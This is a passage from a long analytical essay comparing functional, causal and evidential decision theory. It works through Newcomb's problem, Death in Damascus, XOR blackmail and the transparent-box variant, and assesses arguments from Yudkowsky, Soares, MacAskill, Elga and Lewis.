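The test is also an imperfect guide to logical dependence. It can suggest a dependence where there is none. Suppose a predictor looks up whether people have signed contracts to one-box, and goes by nationality if they haven't. A follower of CDT would pay to sign such a contract, although the predictor knows nothing about how she reasons. The test can also miss a dependence. If the agent's psychological twin already exists in a distant room, binding herself to cooperate has no effect on the twin, so she would not pay to do it. But according to Yudkowsky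 and Soares, the twin's choice depends on the algorithm they share. The test detects whether an earlier act could have *caused* a different forecast. In ordinary versions of Newcomb's problem, an earlier act could have done so, and the predictor has also modelled the agent.

### Does a common cause already explain the match?

The predictor examined the agent yesterday, and her state at the time caused both its forecast and her choice. This common cause might seem to explain the match completely, as the lesion explains why smoking is correlated with cancer.

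In reply, Yudkowsky and Soares describe two calculators on different sides of the universe, one made by humans and the other by aliens who discovered arithmetic independently. The two calculators give the same answers, though they need not share any history, as calculators on Earth do. Two species might similarly arrive at the same decision theory. So computing the same function is enough to make outputs match, even without a common cause.

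The reply doesn't fully answer the objection, because Newcomb's predictor is not on the other side of the universe and there is a common cause. But a shared history explains only part of the match. It explains why both devices are adders, while arithmetic explains why adders display 7336 for this sum and not 3159. Similarly, yesterday's examination explains why the predictor has a model of the agent's algorithm, but the algorithm determines what the model returns. In the smoking lesion problem, by contrast, nothing on the path from lesion to cancer computes what the agent will decide.

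A causal decision theorist can accept all of this and still hold the forecast fixed when she considers a different act, because explaining why the forecast and the act match does not settle whether to vary the forecast when imagining a different act.

### Changing the act or changing the output

What we vary matters more than any of the three premises. The conclusion follows from them only if supposing that the agent chooses differently means supposing that her algorithm returns a different *output*. CDT instead supposes that her hand moves differently while everything her act doesn't cause, including what her algorithm returns in the predictor's model, stays the same.

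Yudkowsky and Soares use the philosophical distinction between types and tokens to explain the contrast between CDT and FDT. The word "banana" contains three letter types (b, a and n) and six letter tokens. When comparing options, a follower of CDT imagines changing a single token, her own act here and now, whereas a follower of FDT imagines changing the type, so that the output of her decision procedure changes wherever anyone computes it, including inside the predictor's model.

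They compare CDT's supposition to imagining that a working calculator displays 3159 for 6288 + 1048 while the sum remains 7336. If the predictor is perfect, an agent who two-boxes and says "I would have left with nothing if I had taken one box" is describing an impossible case in which the predictor made a mistake. Any deterministic agent has to imagine some impossibilities, so in the MIRI exchange Soares objects only that CDT imagines the wrong ones.

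Death in Damascus shows how harmful this can be. In this problem, Death will be waiting in whichever city the agent picks. Suppose she is in Damascus, fleeing to Aleppo costs $1,000, and survival is worth $1,000,000 to her. For $1 she can buy a truly random coin that even Death cannot predict. If she flips it to pick the city, she has a 50% chance of survival.

A follower of CDT turns the coin down. Let q be the probability she gives to Death being in Damascus. Because she holds Death's location fixed, she values her options as follows:

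- Staying: (1 − q) × $1,000,000.
- Fleeing: q × $1,000,000 − $1,000.
- Tossing the coin: $500,000 − $500 − $1 = $499,499, since it sends her to Aleppo half the time.

Whatever q is, at least one of the two options, staying or fleeing, looks worth $499,500 or more. So she keeps her dollar and goes to a city where she knows she will die. Yudkowsky and Soares argue that agents who follow more sophisticated versions of CDT, adjusting their beliefs about their own choice until those beliefs are stable, also refuse the coin.

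This is a serious problem for CDT even for readers with no sympathy for one-boxing. But it supports only part of their case. EDT also recommends the coin, because the agent is certain to die conditional on choosing either city without it. The example shows that CDT leaves out relevant information about the predictor, but it doesn't show that this information has to be about a shared algorithm.

### What to hold fixed if the laws are deterministic

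A causal decision theorist could reply that FDT's own suppositions are much stranger, since a predictor can make a mistake but an algorithm cannot return anything other than what it does return. This reply is weaker if the laws of nature are deterministic, meaning that the laws and the state of the world at any one time settle everything else that happens. *Causal decision theory, context, and determinism* (McNamara, 2024) summarises the standard theory of counterfactuals, on which any difference in the present would, under determinism, require either a violation of the laws or a different distant past.

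In *Confession of a causal decision theorist*, the philosopher Adam Elga (2021) builds on examples by Arif Ahmed to turn this into a dilemma. Let D be the proposition that a particular deterministic theory is true. The agent is more than 50% confident of D. Let H be the proposition that the state of the world at the start of 1900, together with D, implies that she raises her hand now. She faces two problems, and in each she can raise her hand or not.

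In *Betting on the laws*, an agent wins a prize if she raises her hand and the proposition D is true, or if she keeps her hand down and D is false. It seems obvious that she should raise it.

*Newcomb on the past.* She gets M if H is true, and a smaller amount, T, if she keeps her hand down. She cannot affect the state of the world in 1900, so keeping her hand down is better by T whether or not H is true. The same reasoning supports two-boxing, and a causal decision theorist should apparently accept it.

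Elga proves that no theory can give both answers if it values each act by supposing the act and averaging over the resulting probabilities, as the standard versions of CDT and EDT do. If D is true, the agent raises her hand exactly when H is true, so two of the combinations below are impossible. The letters stand for the probabilities of the other combinations under each supposition.

| | H and D | H, not D | Neither | D, not H |
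|---|---|---|---|---|
| She raises her hand | a | b | c | 0 |
| She keeps it down | 0 | d | f | e |

She wins the bet on the laws with probability a if she raises her hand and with probability d + f if she doesn't. Recommending that she raise it therefore requires

d + f < a.

In the other problem, raising her hand is worth M × (a + b), and keeping it down is worth M × d + T. For keeping it down to be better however small T is compared with M, a + b cannot be greater than d. So

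a ≤ d − b.

Combining the two gives d + f < d − b, so b + f would have to be negative, which is impossible for probabilities.

In *Absolution of a Causal Decision Theorist*, Melissa Fusco (2023) defends CDT by treating the laws as a predictor. The prizes affect what the agent expects to do, which affects what she thinks the laws predict. When she bets on the laws, she becomes confident that she will raise her hand, and therefore that H is true. In the Newcomb problem, she becomes confident of the opposite. So even if she starts both problems with the same probabilities, they differ by the time she acts. Elga's proof shows that no single set of probabilities supports both choices, but according to Fusco, it doesn't rule out that an agent who starts from one set can rationally make both.

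Fusco replies that if the agent faces both problems at once, the payoffs add up to a new problem. Unless T is larger than the prize for the bet, keeping her hand down no longer dominates, so CDT is not committed to recommending it.

This is a good answer to the conflict between the two verdicts, but Elga has another result that needs only one problem. Say the agent is 90% confident of D, and supposing either act leaves this confidence unchanged. If she supposes that she raises her hand, H must have a probability of at least 90%, because D and a raised hand together guarantee H. If she supposes that she doesn't, H can have a probability of at most 10%. So the probability of H must vary with the act she supposes. As long as she is more than 50% confident of D, no way of supposing can hold both the past and the laws fixed, however her expectations about her own act change. Fusco doesn't say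 which should be given up, and she regards this neutrality as an advantage of her defence.

Others do choose what to hold fixed. Elga describes theories that let the laws vary with the act and theories that let the past vary. In *Decision, causality, and predetermination*, Boris Kment proposes holding fixed everything the decision doesn't causally affect and evaluating each option on the assumption that it is compatible with those facts.

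Elga's proofs treat propositions as sets of possible worlds, so they hold logic fixed. FDT lets logic vary instead. The agent supposes that her algorithm returned an output it could not have returned, which contradicts a truth of mathematics rather than a law of nature or a fact about 1900. So objecting that FDT requires an impossible supposition is not enough, because under determinism every theory has to give up something it would be natural to hold fixed.

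Philosophers have detailed theories of what would follow from a small violation of the laws of nature, but Yudkowsky and Soares admit that there is no satisfactory account of what would follow from an algorithm giving a different output. They call this the main drawback of FDT compared with CDT. When MacAskill tries to imagine that 6288 + 1048 is not 7336, he ends up with a universe without atoms or electrons, where nobody would care how many boxes they took. Yudkowsky and Soares respond that mathematicians reason comfortably about what would follow from open conjectures, at least some of which must be false, and that FDT needs only a narrow part of that ability. This gives some reason to hope for an account, but it is harder to reason about a claim already known to be false than about one that might be true.

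### From lesion to predictor by small steps

MacAskill also argues that there is no sharp line between a statistical regularity and a prediction, and that FDT must therefore change its verdict at some arbitrary point. He describes two series of cases.

In one of MacAskill's cases, a physical condition S, such as a lesion, makes people inclined to one-box and also causes money to be in the opaque box. FDT recommends two-boxing. In a second case, S affects the money through another agent, who looks at S, sees that it will make the chooser one-box, and fills the box. MacAskill presumes that a defender of FDT would now recommend one-boxing, and asks why it should matter so much that S acts through an agent. There are also intermediate cases, where the other agent only partly understands what it is doing.

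The defender doesn't have to accept this. Someone who looks for a lesion and fills the box when she finds it is like someone who checks a passport. It doesn't matter that she is an agent, so a nurse and a machine that read the same scan should be treated the same way. The verdict should change only if she works out how the chooser will reason, given S, and fills the box according to the result.

In the other series, S itself gradually becomes more complicated until it resembles a predictor. MacAskill says that at some point in the series, a tiny change in S's physical makeup must switch the recommendation from taking two boxes to taking one, which he finds very implausible.

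EDT switches from two-boxing to one-boxing as accuracy rises past 50.05%, but the switch matters little because EDT values the two acts almost equally near that point. If logical dependence is either present or absent, a trivial physical difference is enough to make FDT jump from preferring two boxes by $1,000 to preferring one box by $979,000. It is therefore not an adequate reply that every theory has such switching points.

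The jump disappears if dependence comes in degrees. With c again as the probability that the predictor correctly computes the algorithm, one-boxing is worth c × $1,000,000 − $1,000 more than two-boxing. This difference rises smoothly from −$1,000 and passes zero at c = 0.001, where the agent is indifferent. A gradual series of cases would then change the value gradually, as it does under EDT.

But c measures how often a predictor succeeds in computing the whole algorithm. MacAskill's series contains processes that resemble part of the algorithm, or resemble it loosely. The calculator example doesn't help with these, because a damaged calculator is still a device for adding. A defender of FDT needs a measure of partial dependence that covers these cases and is precise even when the dependence is small. At these payoffs, a dependence of one part in a thousand is enough to justify one-boxing,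 so if a lesion that shapes how people deliberate had even that much, FDT would imply that the agent should not smoke.

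## How to calculate a choice from logical dependence

Suppose an agent already knows which events depend on the output of her decision algorithm, and how strongly. Working out what to do is then mechanical, and FDT borrows most of the machinery from CDT:

1. Draw a graph of the situation that includes a point, or "node", for the output of her decision algorithm.
2. Draw an arrow from that node to her act, and one to every prediction or copy of her decision.
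3. For each option, set the node to that option by intervention and recompute only what lies downstream.
4. Calculate the expected utility of each result.
5. Output the option with the highest value.

A follower of CDT carries out the same steps but intervenes on her physical act. *Cheating Death in Damascus* (Soares and Levinstein, 2017) summarizes the difference as "Intervene on the algorithm, not on the action."

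### The equation

Yudkowsky and Soares write the procedure as

FDT(P, G, x) = argmaxₐ E(V | do(FDT(P, G, x) = a)).

P is the agent's probability distribution, G is her graph, and x is what she has observed. V is the utility she ends up with, and E is its expected value. The letter a stands for each available act in turn, and "argmax" selects the act that makes the expression after it largest. The do-operator is Pearl's, as in CDT.

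FDT(P, G, x) appears on both sides of the equation. On the left, it is the choice that the procedure returns. On the right, where the paper underlines "FDT", it is a node in the agent's model that stands for an output she has not yet worked out. She needs only a name for this output, not its value, so the definition isn't circular. A theorem that the logician Stephen Kleene proved in 1938 shows how to build programs that contain accurate descriptions of themselves.

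In the same notation, the other two theories pick the act that maximises these quantities:

- EDT: E(V | Obs = x, Act = a)
- CDT: E(V | Obs = x, do(Act = a))

FDT differs from EDT and CDT in how it treats the observation x, as well as in its point of intervention. EDT and CDT agents condition on x, which rules out every possibility in which they observe something else. In FDT, x only determines which node the agent intervenes on, and possibilities that conflict with x keep their probabilities. This makes no difference in Newcomb's problem, where the agent sees nothing relevant before choosing, but it matters a great deal when the boxes are transparent.

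All three formulas give the same answer whenever everything that correlates with the act does so because the act causes it.

Yudkowsky and Soares first consider an operator that would apply to any logical sentence. An agent could use it to ask how probable the Riemann hypothesis would be if the twin prime conjecture were false. They don't know how to define such an operator, so they instead use a graph that specifies what changes when the decision algorithm's output changes.

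### Why the output needs its own node

In *A Comparison of Decision Algorithms on Newcomblike Problems*, Altair (2013) uses an example adapted from Yudkowsky to show why an ordinary causal graph cannot represent the match between two computations. Mayan engineers build a calculating device out of cords and pegs, while Chinese cartographers automate the abacus. Neither group knows of the other, and both enter 758,439 × 990,452. An observer who hasn't worked out the product thinks its third digit is equally likely to be odd or even. If she then sees an odd digit on the Chinese device, she should be practically certain that the Mayan one shows an odd digit too.

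If the graph contains only the two devices, with no arrow between them, her probability stays at one half. Adding a common cause doesn't fix this. It can explain why both devices are multipliers, but once she has inspected them and knows that they are, it gives her no further information. The two displays are then independent again, and her probability is back to one half.

Yudkowsky's remedy is to add a node for the product itself, with an arrow to each display. The displays keep separate nodes because one device might have a faulty carry mechanism. The example also strengthens the earlier reply to the common-cause objection. The observer's remaining uncertainty is about arithmetic, so learning more about the devices' shared history would not remove it unless that helped her calculate the product.

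### Newcomb's problem and the smoking lesion

In the FDT graph for Newcomb's problem, the output node has one arrow to the act and one to the prediction, which determines the contents of the opaque box. If the agent sets the node to "one-box", she one-boxes and the box is full with probability 0.99. If she sets it to "two-box", that probability is 0.01. The expected payoffs are therefore the same as under EDT, $990,000 for one-boxing and $11,000 for two-boxing, so she one-boxes.

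An agent who knows that she follows FDT can already be 99% sure that the box is full, but she still won't take the extra $1,000. She evaluates two-boxing by setting the node for her algorithm's output to "two-box", which lowers the probability of a full box to 0.01 however confident she was beforehand. She can evaluate an option this way even if she is certain she won't take it, whereas EDT's conditional probability is undefined in that case.

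FDT and EDT give different answers in the smoking lesion problem because the algorithm's output node has an arrow to the act but none to cancer. In Yudkowsky and Soares's model, the lesion changes how much people enjoy smoking, so people with and without it have different utilities and run the algorithm on different inputs. The agent doesn't know which input is hers. If she has the lesion with probability p, then supposing that the algorithm returns "smoke" on the smoking-lover's input changes her act only with probability p. Her chance of cancer is the same either way, so smoking has the higher expected utility, by p × $1,000.

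One node can also determine the actions of many people. Suppose ten agents can each spend $1,000 to vote, and each receives $1,000,000 if all ten do. If they all follow FDT and reason alike, voting is worth $999,000 to each and abstaining is worth nothing. A CDT agent treats the other nine votes as fixed. Yudkowsky and Soares say she won't vote unless she is already convinced that the others will, though at these payoffs she only needs to think this more than 0.1% likely.

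When the players in a prisoner's dilemma reason only partly alike, Altair draws a second arrow to the other player's choice, from a node for whatever else might determine it. If that node fully determines the choice, as when the other player cooperates no matter what, the agent defects.

### Death in Damascus

Death has written down the city where he will look for the agent tomorrow, and he predicts her perfectly. Survival is worth $1,000,000 to her, and fleeing from Damascus to Aleppo costs $1,000. In the FDT graph, the output node has one arrow to her journey and another to Death's appointment book. If the output is to stay, Death will be in Damascus and she will die with her money unspent. If the output is to flee, he will be in Aleppo and she will die $1,000 poorer, so she stays.

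The journey needs a cost because otherwise both options would be equally bad, and no theory could recommend the wrong one.

A follower of CDT cannot settle on either city. Suppose she is 90% sure that she will stay. Since Death is never wrong, she must also be 90% sure that he will be in Damascus. Holding his location fixed, she values her options as follows:

- Staying: 0.1 × $1,000,000 = $100,000.
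- Fleeing: 0.9 × $1,000,000 − $1,000 = $899,000.

She therefore plans to flee. But now she should expect Death in Aleppo, so staying looks better. Once she plans to stay, fleeing looks better again. Gibbard and Harper called such a case unstable.

Yudkowsky and Soares describe four ways out of the loop. She can ignore her own plans while carrying them out, or go on revising her beliefs until Death arrives. She can also stop after some number of rounds and follow the latest calculation, or randomise with a device that Death can predict. Joyce defends a version of the last of these. She shifts her confidence gradually towards whichever option looks better until the two look equally good. If q is her probability of staying, this happens when

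(1 − q) × $1,000,000 = q × $1,000,000 − $1,000,

so q = 0.5005.

Causal decision theorists disagree about what she should do next. Joyce permits either act, while Frank Arntzenius thinks that CDT settles only what she should believe about her choice. Soares and Levinstein assume that she flips a coin whose bias matches her beliefs, since otherwise those beliefs would be badly calibrated. She then dies every time and pays for the trip 49.95% of the time, which costs her $499.50 on average.

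That loss depends on their assumption, because Joyce would also allow her to stay. Soares and Levinstein therefore add a case that they think no standard version of CDT can get right. In Death on Olympus, surviving is worth $1,000 and travel to Aleppo is free. The agent can also pay $1,001 to climb Mount Olympus, and if she dies there, she gets to talk with the gods, which is worth $1,501 to her.

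| | Death in Aleppo | Death in Damascus | Death on Olympus |
|---|---|---|---|
| She goes to Aleppo | $0 | $1,000 | $1,000 |
| She stays in Damascus | $1,000 | $0 | $1,000 |
| She climbs Olympus | −$1 | −$1 | $500 |

Climbing is worse than either city in every column, so CDT rules it out whatever she believes about Death's location. But Death will be wherever she goes, so FDT compares only the cells where they meet. These are worth $0 in either city and $500 if she climbs, so under FDT she climbs.

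### XOR blackmail

EDT also recommends staying in Damascus and climbing Olympus. *Toward Idealized Decision Theory* (Soares and Fallenstein, 2015) introduced the XOR blackmail problem to separate EDT from FDT without relying on the smoking lesion.

An agent hears a rumour that her house has termites, which would cost her $1,000,000. An honest predictor that makes no mistakes finds out whether the rumour is true. It then sends her a letter asking for $1,000 in only two cases: there are no termites and she will pay on receiving the letter, or there are termites and she won't pay on receiving it. The letter explains this rule. Before any letter arrives, the probability of termites is 1%.

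| | Termites (1%) | No termites (99%) | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| She would pay | No letter; loses $1,000,000 | Letter; pays $1,000 | $10,990 |
| She would refuse | Letter; loses $1,000,000 | No letter; loses nothing | $10,000 |

In FDT's graph, the output node has arrows to her response and to the predictor's decision to send the letter, but none to the termites. Her output therefore affects whether she pays and when she gets a letter, but not whether she has termites. Refusing saves her $990 on average, so she refuses.

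A follower of EDT who receives the letter reasons that paying would mean there are no termites and she loses $1,000, while refusing would mean she loses $1,000,000, so she pays. The tickle defence doesn't help her, since she would pay even with perfect knowledge of her own desires.

Followers of CDT also refuse, because paying has no effect on the termites. But they disagree with followers of FDT about what would have happened if they had paid. Suppose each has received the letter and has termites. The follower of CDT thinks she would still have received it and would have lost $1,001,000, which implies that an infallible predictor made a mistake. The follower of FDT thinks the letter would never have come.

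Soares and Levinstein make a mistake here in explaining FDT's verdict. Their agent reasons that if there are termites and she pays, she will lose $1,001,000. But in the alternatives FDT considers, an agent who would pay gets no letter if she has termites, so she never pays the thousand. FDT still recommends refusing, because paying and refusing cost the same if there are termites, and refusing costs less if there are none.

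### Transparent boxes and Parfit's hitchhiker

In Gary Drescher's version of Newcomb's problem, both boxes are transparent. The predictor, again 99% accurate, puts $1,000,000 in the second box if it predicts that the agent will leave the $1,000 behind if she sees that both boxes are full. In this case, the agent sees that both are full.

EDT and CDT recommend taking both boxes because, given a full box, two-boxing is worth $1,001,000 and one-boxing is worth $1,000,000. But a predictor can foresee this reasoning, so people who follow it will usually find the box empty.

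The FDT graph for this problem has two output nodes, one for what the algorithm returns on seeing a full box and one for what it returns on seeing an empty one. The prediction depends on the full-box node. It also determines what the agent sees, and therefore which node controls her act. Suppose she would take both boxes on finding the second one empty. If her output on seeing a full box is to one-box, the predictor gets this right 99% of the time and she receives $1,000,000. The other 1% of the time she finds an empty box and takes the $1,000. So the values in advance are

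- one-boxing on a full box: 0.99 × $1,000,000 + 0.01 × $1,000 = $990,010;
- two-boxing on a full box: 0.01 × $1,001,000 + 0.99 × $1,000 = $11,000.

She leaves the $1,000, even though she can see the million.

She gets this result only if she doesn't condition on what she sees. Yudkowsky and Soares add the condition "Obs = full" to their formula for this case, but neither their calculations nor the general equation includes it. If she applied the condition, only the possibilities with a full box would remain, and two-boxing would be worth $1,000 more than one-boxing.

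In Parfit's hitchhiker, an agent is dying in the desert. A driver offers to take her to the city if she will withdraw $1,000 there and hand it over. The driver cannot enforce the deal but detects lies with 99% accuracy. Dying is as bad for the agent as losing $1,000,000. Once the agent is in the city, should she pay?

| Transparent boxes | Parfit's hitchhiker |
|---|---|
| She sees a full box | She arrives in the city |
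| She leaves the $1,000 | She pays the $1,000 |
| She takes both boxes | She keeps her money |
| She finds an empty box | The driver leaves her in the desert |

Suppose the agent has $1,000 in the bank and the driver is equally good at recognising honest promises. Counting survival as $1,000,000, she ends up with $1,000,000 if she is rescued and pays, $1,001,000 if she is rescued and doesn't pay, and $1,000 if she is left behind. Being willing to pay is then worth $990,010 and being unwilling $11,000, the same as with the boxes. The assumption about empty boxes also holds here, because she has to keep her money if she is left in the desert.

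Many people would pay the driver but take both boxes. Yudkowsky and Soares attribute this difference to framing and think people should give up the $1,000 in both problems. *On Functional Decision Theory*, a critical review of their paper, defends taking both boxes as the rational choice when the boxes are transparent.

FDT doesn't recommend firmness at any price. In another of Soares and Fallenstein's problems, a blackmailer can start a program that will publish a secret, costing her and her victim $1,000,000 each, unless the victim pays $1,000. She starts it only if she predicts payment. Followers of EDT and CDT pay once the program is running. Suppose the blackmailer always recognises a payer but mistakes a refuser for one with probability e. Being a payer costs $1,000, while being a refuser costs e × $1,000,000 on average. At an error rate of 0.09%, refusing costs $900, so a follower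 of FDT refuses even with the letter in her hand, when she knows that this will cost her the full million. Above 0.1%, she pays. (Yudkowsky and Soares give 0.011% as a rate at which she pays, apparently meaning 0.11%.)

### When she must choose a policy

With transparent boxes, one-boxing when the box is full is better whatever the agent would do if it were empty, so the agent can decide what to do about a full box first. In some other problems, the best choice in one situation depends on what the agent would choose in another.

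Suppose two copies of a program must each say "left" or "right" without communicating. One sees a red card and the other a green card. If their answers differ, each copy earns $100. The copy with the red card intervenes on the node for its output on red. If it considers either answer equally likely on green, "left" and "right" each have an expected value of $50, so it has to break the tie, for example by choosing the answer that comes first alphabetically. The copy with the green card faces the same tie and breaks it in the same way, so both say "left" and neither earns anything.

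The solution is to choose a policy, a rule that fixes an answer for every card:

| Answer on red | Answer on green | Payment to each |
|---|---|---|
| Left | Left | $0 |
| Left | Right | $100 |
| Right | Left | $100 |
| Right | Right | $0 |

The two good policies are still tied, but the tie is now harmless. Both copies compare whole policies, break the tie in favour of the same one, and then look up their own card in it.

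Arbital's *Introduction to Logical Decision Theory for Analytic Philosophers* states FDT in terms of policies from the start. The agent finds the policy π with the highest expected utility, supposing that her algorithm outputs π, and then applies π to what she observes. As McAllister (2011) points out for a closely related theory in *Wei Dai's Updateless Decision Theory*, she can find the best policy before she observes anything and then only has to remember it.

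Yudkowsky and Soares also prefer to intervene on policies. They use acts in their equation to keep the exposition simple, and believe the difference matters only in problems with more than one agent.

### From Drescher to functional decision theory

FDT combines ideas that several people developed over about a decade. Drescher's book *Good and Real* (2006) contains the transparent-box version of Newcomb's problem and, according to Altair, decision schemes similar to the later ones. Arbital takes an example from him that resembles Elga's, in which a person, by raising her hand today, controls whether the universe a billion years ago was in a state that would lead to her raising it. This example varies an ordinary act and has no separate node for an algorithm. It also involves no observation, so it doesn't settle whether an agent should update on what it observes. The transparent-box problem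 requires an answer to that question, and the two theories that followed treat observations differently.

Wei Dai's *Towards a New Decision Theory*, posted on the online forum LessWrong in August 2009, describes an agent as a program S that receives an input X containing all its memories and sense data. For each possible output Y, S works out what would follow if it returned Y on X. These consequences include the effects on every program that calls S or a logically equivalent subroutine. The physical universe counts as one such program. The agent infers these consequences with a "mathematical intuition" module, without cutting any arrows. Dai leaves this module as an open problem.

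The theory became known as updateless decision theory (UDT) because the agent never revises its probabilities in light of X. Dai shows that the agent can still act as if it had learned something. Suppose an urn holds five red and five white balls. Before each draw, the agent must state the probability that the next ball will be red, and better forecasts earn a higher score. After one red ball, its best answer is 4/9, just as if it had updated. It receives the input "one red ball so far" only in drawing orders that start with red, so its answer to that input affects its score only in those orders.

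Not updating does change the choice in *counterfactual mugging*, which, according to *Timeline of decision theory*, Vladimir Nesov introduced in March 2009. A perfect predictor tosses a fair coin. If it lands heads, the predictor asks the agent for $100. If it lands tails, the predictor gives her $10,000, provided that she would have paid on heads. She learns that it landed heads. An updateless agent still gives each side of the coin a weight of one half, so paying is worth

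½ × (−$100) + ½ × $10,000 = $4,950,

and refusing is worth nothing. She hands over the $100. Followers of CDT and EDT refuse, although LessWrong's *Updateless Decision Theory* notes that they would have seen the value of agreeing if someone had asked them before the toss.

Yudkowsky summarised his own proposal on the forum within a week of Dai's post, in *Ingredients of Timeless Decision Theory*. He set it out at length the next year in *Timeless Decision Theory* (Yudkowsky 2010), which adds nodes for computations to causal graphs and represents the agent as one of these nodes. The agent intervenes on the output of her own computation, which also changes the output of every other instance and simulation of it. Timeless decision theory (TDT) recommends one-boxing and cooperating with a twin, but it agrees with causal decision theory in problems like the smoking lesion.

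Unlike Dai's agent, a follower of TDT chooses one act at a time and updates on what she has seen. In counterfactual mugging, the coin doesn't depend on her algorithm. Once she has seen heads, she gives tails a probability of zero, and supposing a different output doesn't raise it, so she refuses to pay. In Arbital's analysis of Parfit's hitchhiker, however, she pays even when she is already in the city, because her arrival depends on her algorithm. If she supposes that it returns "refuse" and recomputes the consequences, she is left in the desert. She therefore treats an observation as fixed only if it concerns something her algorithm doesn't influence.

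FDT takes its graph and point of intervention from TDT. It follows UDT in not conditioning on observations and, in the form its authors prefer, in choosing a whole policy.

### Who draws the graph

In every example above, a person drew the graph by hand. Newcomb's problem and the smoking lesion have matching payoffs and probabilities. FDT gives them different verdicts only because Yudkowsky and Soares draw an arrow from the algorithm to the prediction but not from the algorithm to cancer. The calculations cannot justify this choice of arrows because they use the finished graph as an input.

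Yudkowsky and Soares require the structure of logical dependence as an input, just as CDT requires causal structure. Pearl has explained how to infer causal structure from observation and experiment, but nobody has done the same for logical dependence. Altair writes that deciding where to put logical nodes, and which probabilities to attach to them, "is not yet an algorithmic process". According to Arbital, it is doubtful that TDT's graphs can handle anything more complicated than one exact algorithm running in two places. Soares and Levinstein say that FDT also lacks an account of when two algorithms are similar, which it needs when a predictor runs only a decent approximation of the agent.

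Sometimes even the theory's developers are unsure which graph to use. In a case by the philosopher Andy Egan, an agent can press a button that kills all psychopaths. She thinks the world would be better without them, but she would much rather live alongside them than die, and she is confident that only a psychopath would press the button. Soares and Levinstein suggest drawing an arrow from her algorithm's output to whether she is a psychopath, on the grounds that psychopaths are just people who would act in certain ways. On that graph, pressing the button means dying, so she refrains. They also mention a graph in which psychopathy influences her act but doesn't depend on her algorithm. Her probability of being a psychopath is then the same whichever output she supposes, and if it is low enough, she presses the button.

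## How to judge the recommendations

Two people can agree on the graph and the calculations and still disagree about whether the answer is good advice. Yudkowsky and Soares give several arguments for FDT's advice, but they rely most on the claim that people who follow it tend to get more of what they want.

### The argument from payoffs

On the usual figures, one-boxers in Newcomb's problem win $990,000 on average and two-boxers win $11,000. One-boxers therefore ask two-boxers why, if they are so smart, they aren't rich. Gallow's *Riches and Rationality* presents the argument as a conversation between Erica, who one-boxes, and Chloe, who two-boxes. Chloe says she was unlucky and could have won $1,001,000. Erica asks her to imagine making the same choice many times. Over enough rounds, each player's average winnings will almost certainly be close to their expected value, so luck cannot explain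 the gap.

Lewis replies in *Why Ain'cha Rich* that two-boxers never had a choice about the million, because it wasn't in front of them when they chose. The predictor had reserved it for irrational people. According to Yudkowsky and Soares, Joyce replied similarly in 1999 that we shouldn't think less of an agent for being in a situation that punishes rational dispositions.

Lewis then argues that one-boxers don't have to accept this explanation. He imagines a predictor who leaves the million only for people who it predicts will do whatever is irrational according to EDT. Suppose that this is one-boxing. Then an agent who trusts the predictor expects the million if she one-boxes and not if she two-boxes, so EDT recommends one-boxing, which is a contradiction. The same contradiction follows if the irrational act is two-boxing. If EDT ranks the two acts equally, neither is irrational and the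 predictor never leaves a million. But then two-boxing is better by $1,000, so EDT doesn't rank them equally. No such predictor is possible, so a follower of EDT can never expect, when she chooses, that the irrational act will be the richly rewarded one. It is therefore consistent for two-boxers to dismiss the riches and for one-boxers to take them as evidence. Lewis calls this a standoff, and *Richness and rationality* (2018) also concludes that the argument ends in deadlock.

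Defenders of EDT face a further difficulty, which Gallow takes from Gibbard and Harper. In a version with transparent boxes, Erica saw an empty box and took the $1,000, while another player, Fred, saw a full one and left the $1,000 behind. Erica thinks Fred chose badly, though he ended up far richer. She says the comparison is unfair because she and Fred had different evidence and so faced different choices. But once she allows that some comparisons of wealth are unfair, Chloe can say the same about the comparison between herself and Erica. A follower of FDT doesn't have this problem, because she thinks Fred should leave the $1,000. Greene (2018), in *Success-First Decision Theories*, likewise holds that the wealth of EDT's followers in Newcomb problems doesn't vindicate their theory, because their success does not generalise.

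Chloe's proposal is to compare people only when they have had the same opportunities. On the usual figures, the average winnings are:

| | Boxes filled as for a one-boxer | Boxes filled as for a two-boxer |
|---|---|---|
| One-boxing | $990,000 | $10,000 |
| Two-boxing | $991,000 | $11,000 |

Erica compares the top left cell with the bottom right. Chloe compares cells within a column, where two-boxing is always $1,000 better. Chloe thinks an agent's rationality should be judged by how much it adds to the wealth on offer, not by how much it leaves with.

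Her proposal has a problem in another game, where a predictor with 80% accuracy puts $100 behind whichever of two doors it thinks the player will not open. Someone who always opens the black door wins $20 on average, but would have won $80 on average by opening the white door in those same rounds. The same is true with the doors swapped, so both choices are irrational by Chloe's standard. She tries to repair it by comparing strategies that mix the two doors.

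Everyone accepts the figures in the table, but the two sides disagree about whether the agent gets credit for money that the predictor supplied because of how she would choose. The figures favour one-boxing only if she gets that credit.

### Is Newcomb's problem a fair test?

Lewis's reply needs a limit, because otherwise it could excuse any theory from any bad result. The argument from payoffs needs one too. Yudkowsky and Soares imagine "alphabetical decision theory", which says to choose the act whose name comes first in the alphabet. A predictor who rewarded only people who follow this rule would make them rich, but nobody would conclude that the rule was rational.

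Yudkowsky and Soares reply that the alphabetical predictor rewards people for how they decide, whereas Newcomb's predictor responds only to what they will decide. Someone who predictably one-boxes on a whim also gets the million. They call a problem *fair* if the agent's beliefs are accurate and the outcome depends only on her behaviour in that problem. A problem is therefore unfair if it pays people for following EDT or for what they would do in some other problem. They have not found an intuitively fair problem in which FDT does worse than a rival theory.

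Yudkowsky and Soares admit that they cannot define fairness exactly. Suppose a game includes a copy of an agent who follows FDT, and punishes any player who acts as the copy does. The game responds only to acts, but the original agent always loses, while an agent who follows CDT might win. Intuitively, one should instead compare the FDT agent's result with that of a CDT agent who plays against a copy of itself. Yudkowsky and Soares don't know a general way to convert one game into the other.

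Even an exact definition of a fair problem might not be neutral. In *On Functional Decision Theory*, the philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz asks what it means for an outcome to "depend" only on behaviour. If the dependence is evidential, EDT will often do better than FDT. A causal decision theorist will say that Newcomb's problem is unfair, because the outcome also depends on a box's contents, which the agent cannot affect. MacAskill adds that doing best in an undefined class of problems is weak evidence for a theory.

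Lewis's proof may explain why FDT does so well in these problems. The proof also works for FDT if the predictor models the agent's algorithm, because FDT then recommends whichever act the predictor announces it will richly reward. But this assumes that the forecast varies with the algorithm's output, and a causal decision theorist rejects that assumption when she evaluates an act. The fairness test is a good reason to ignore alphabetical decision theory, but we can't use it to decide between FDT and CDT.

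### Binding oneself in advance

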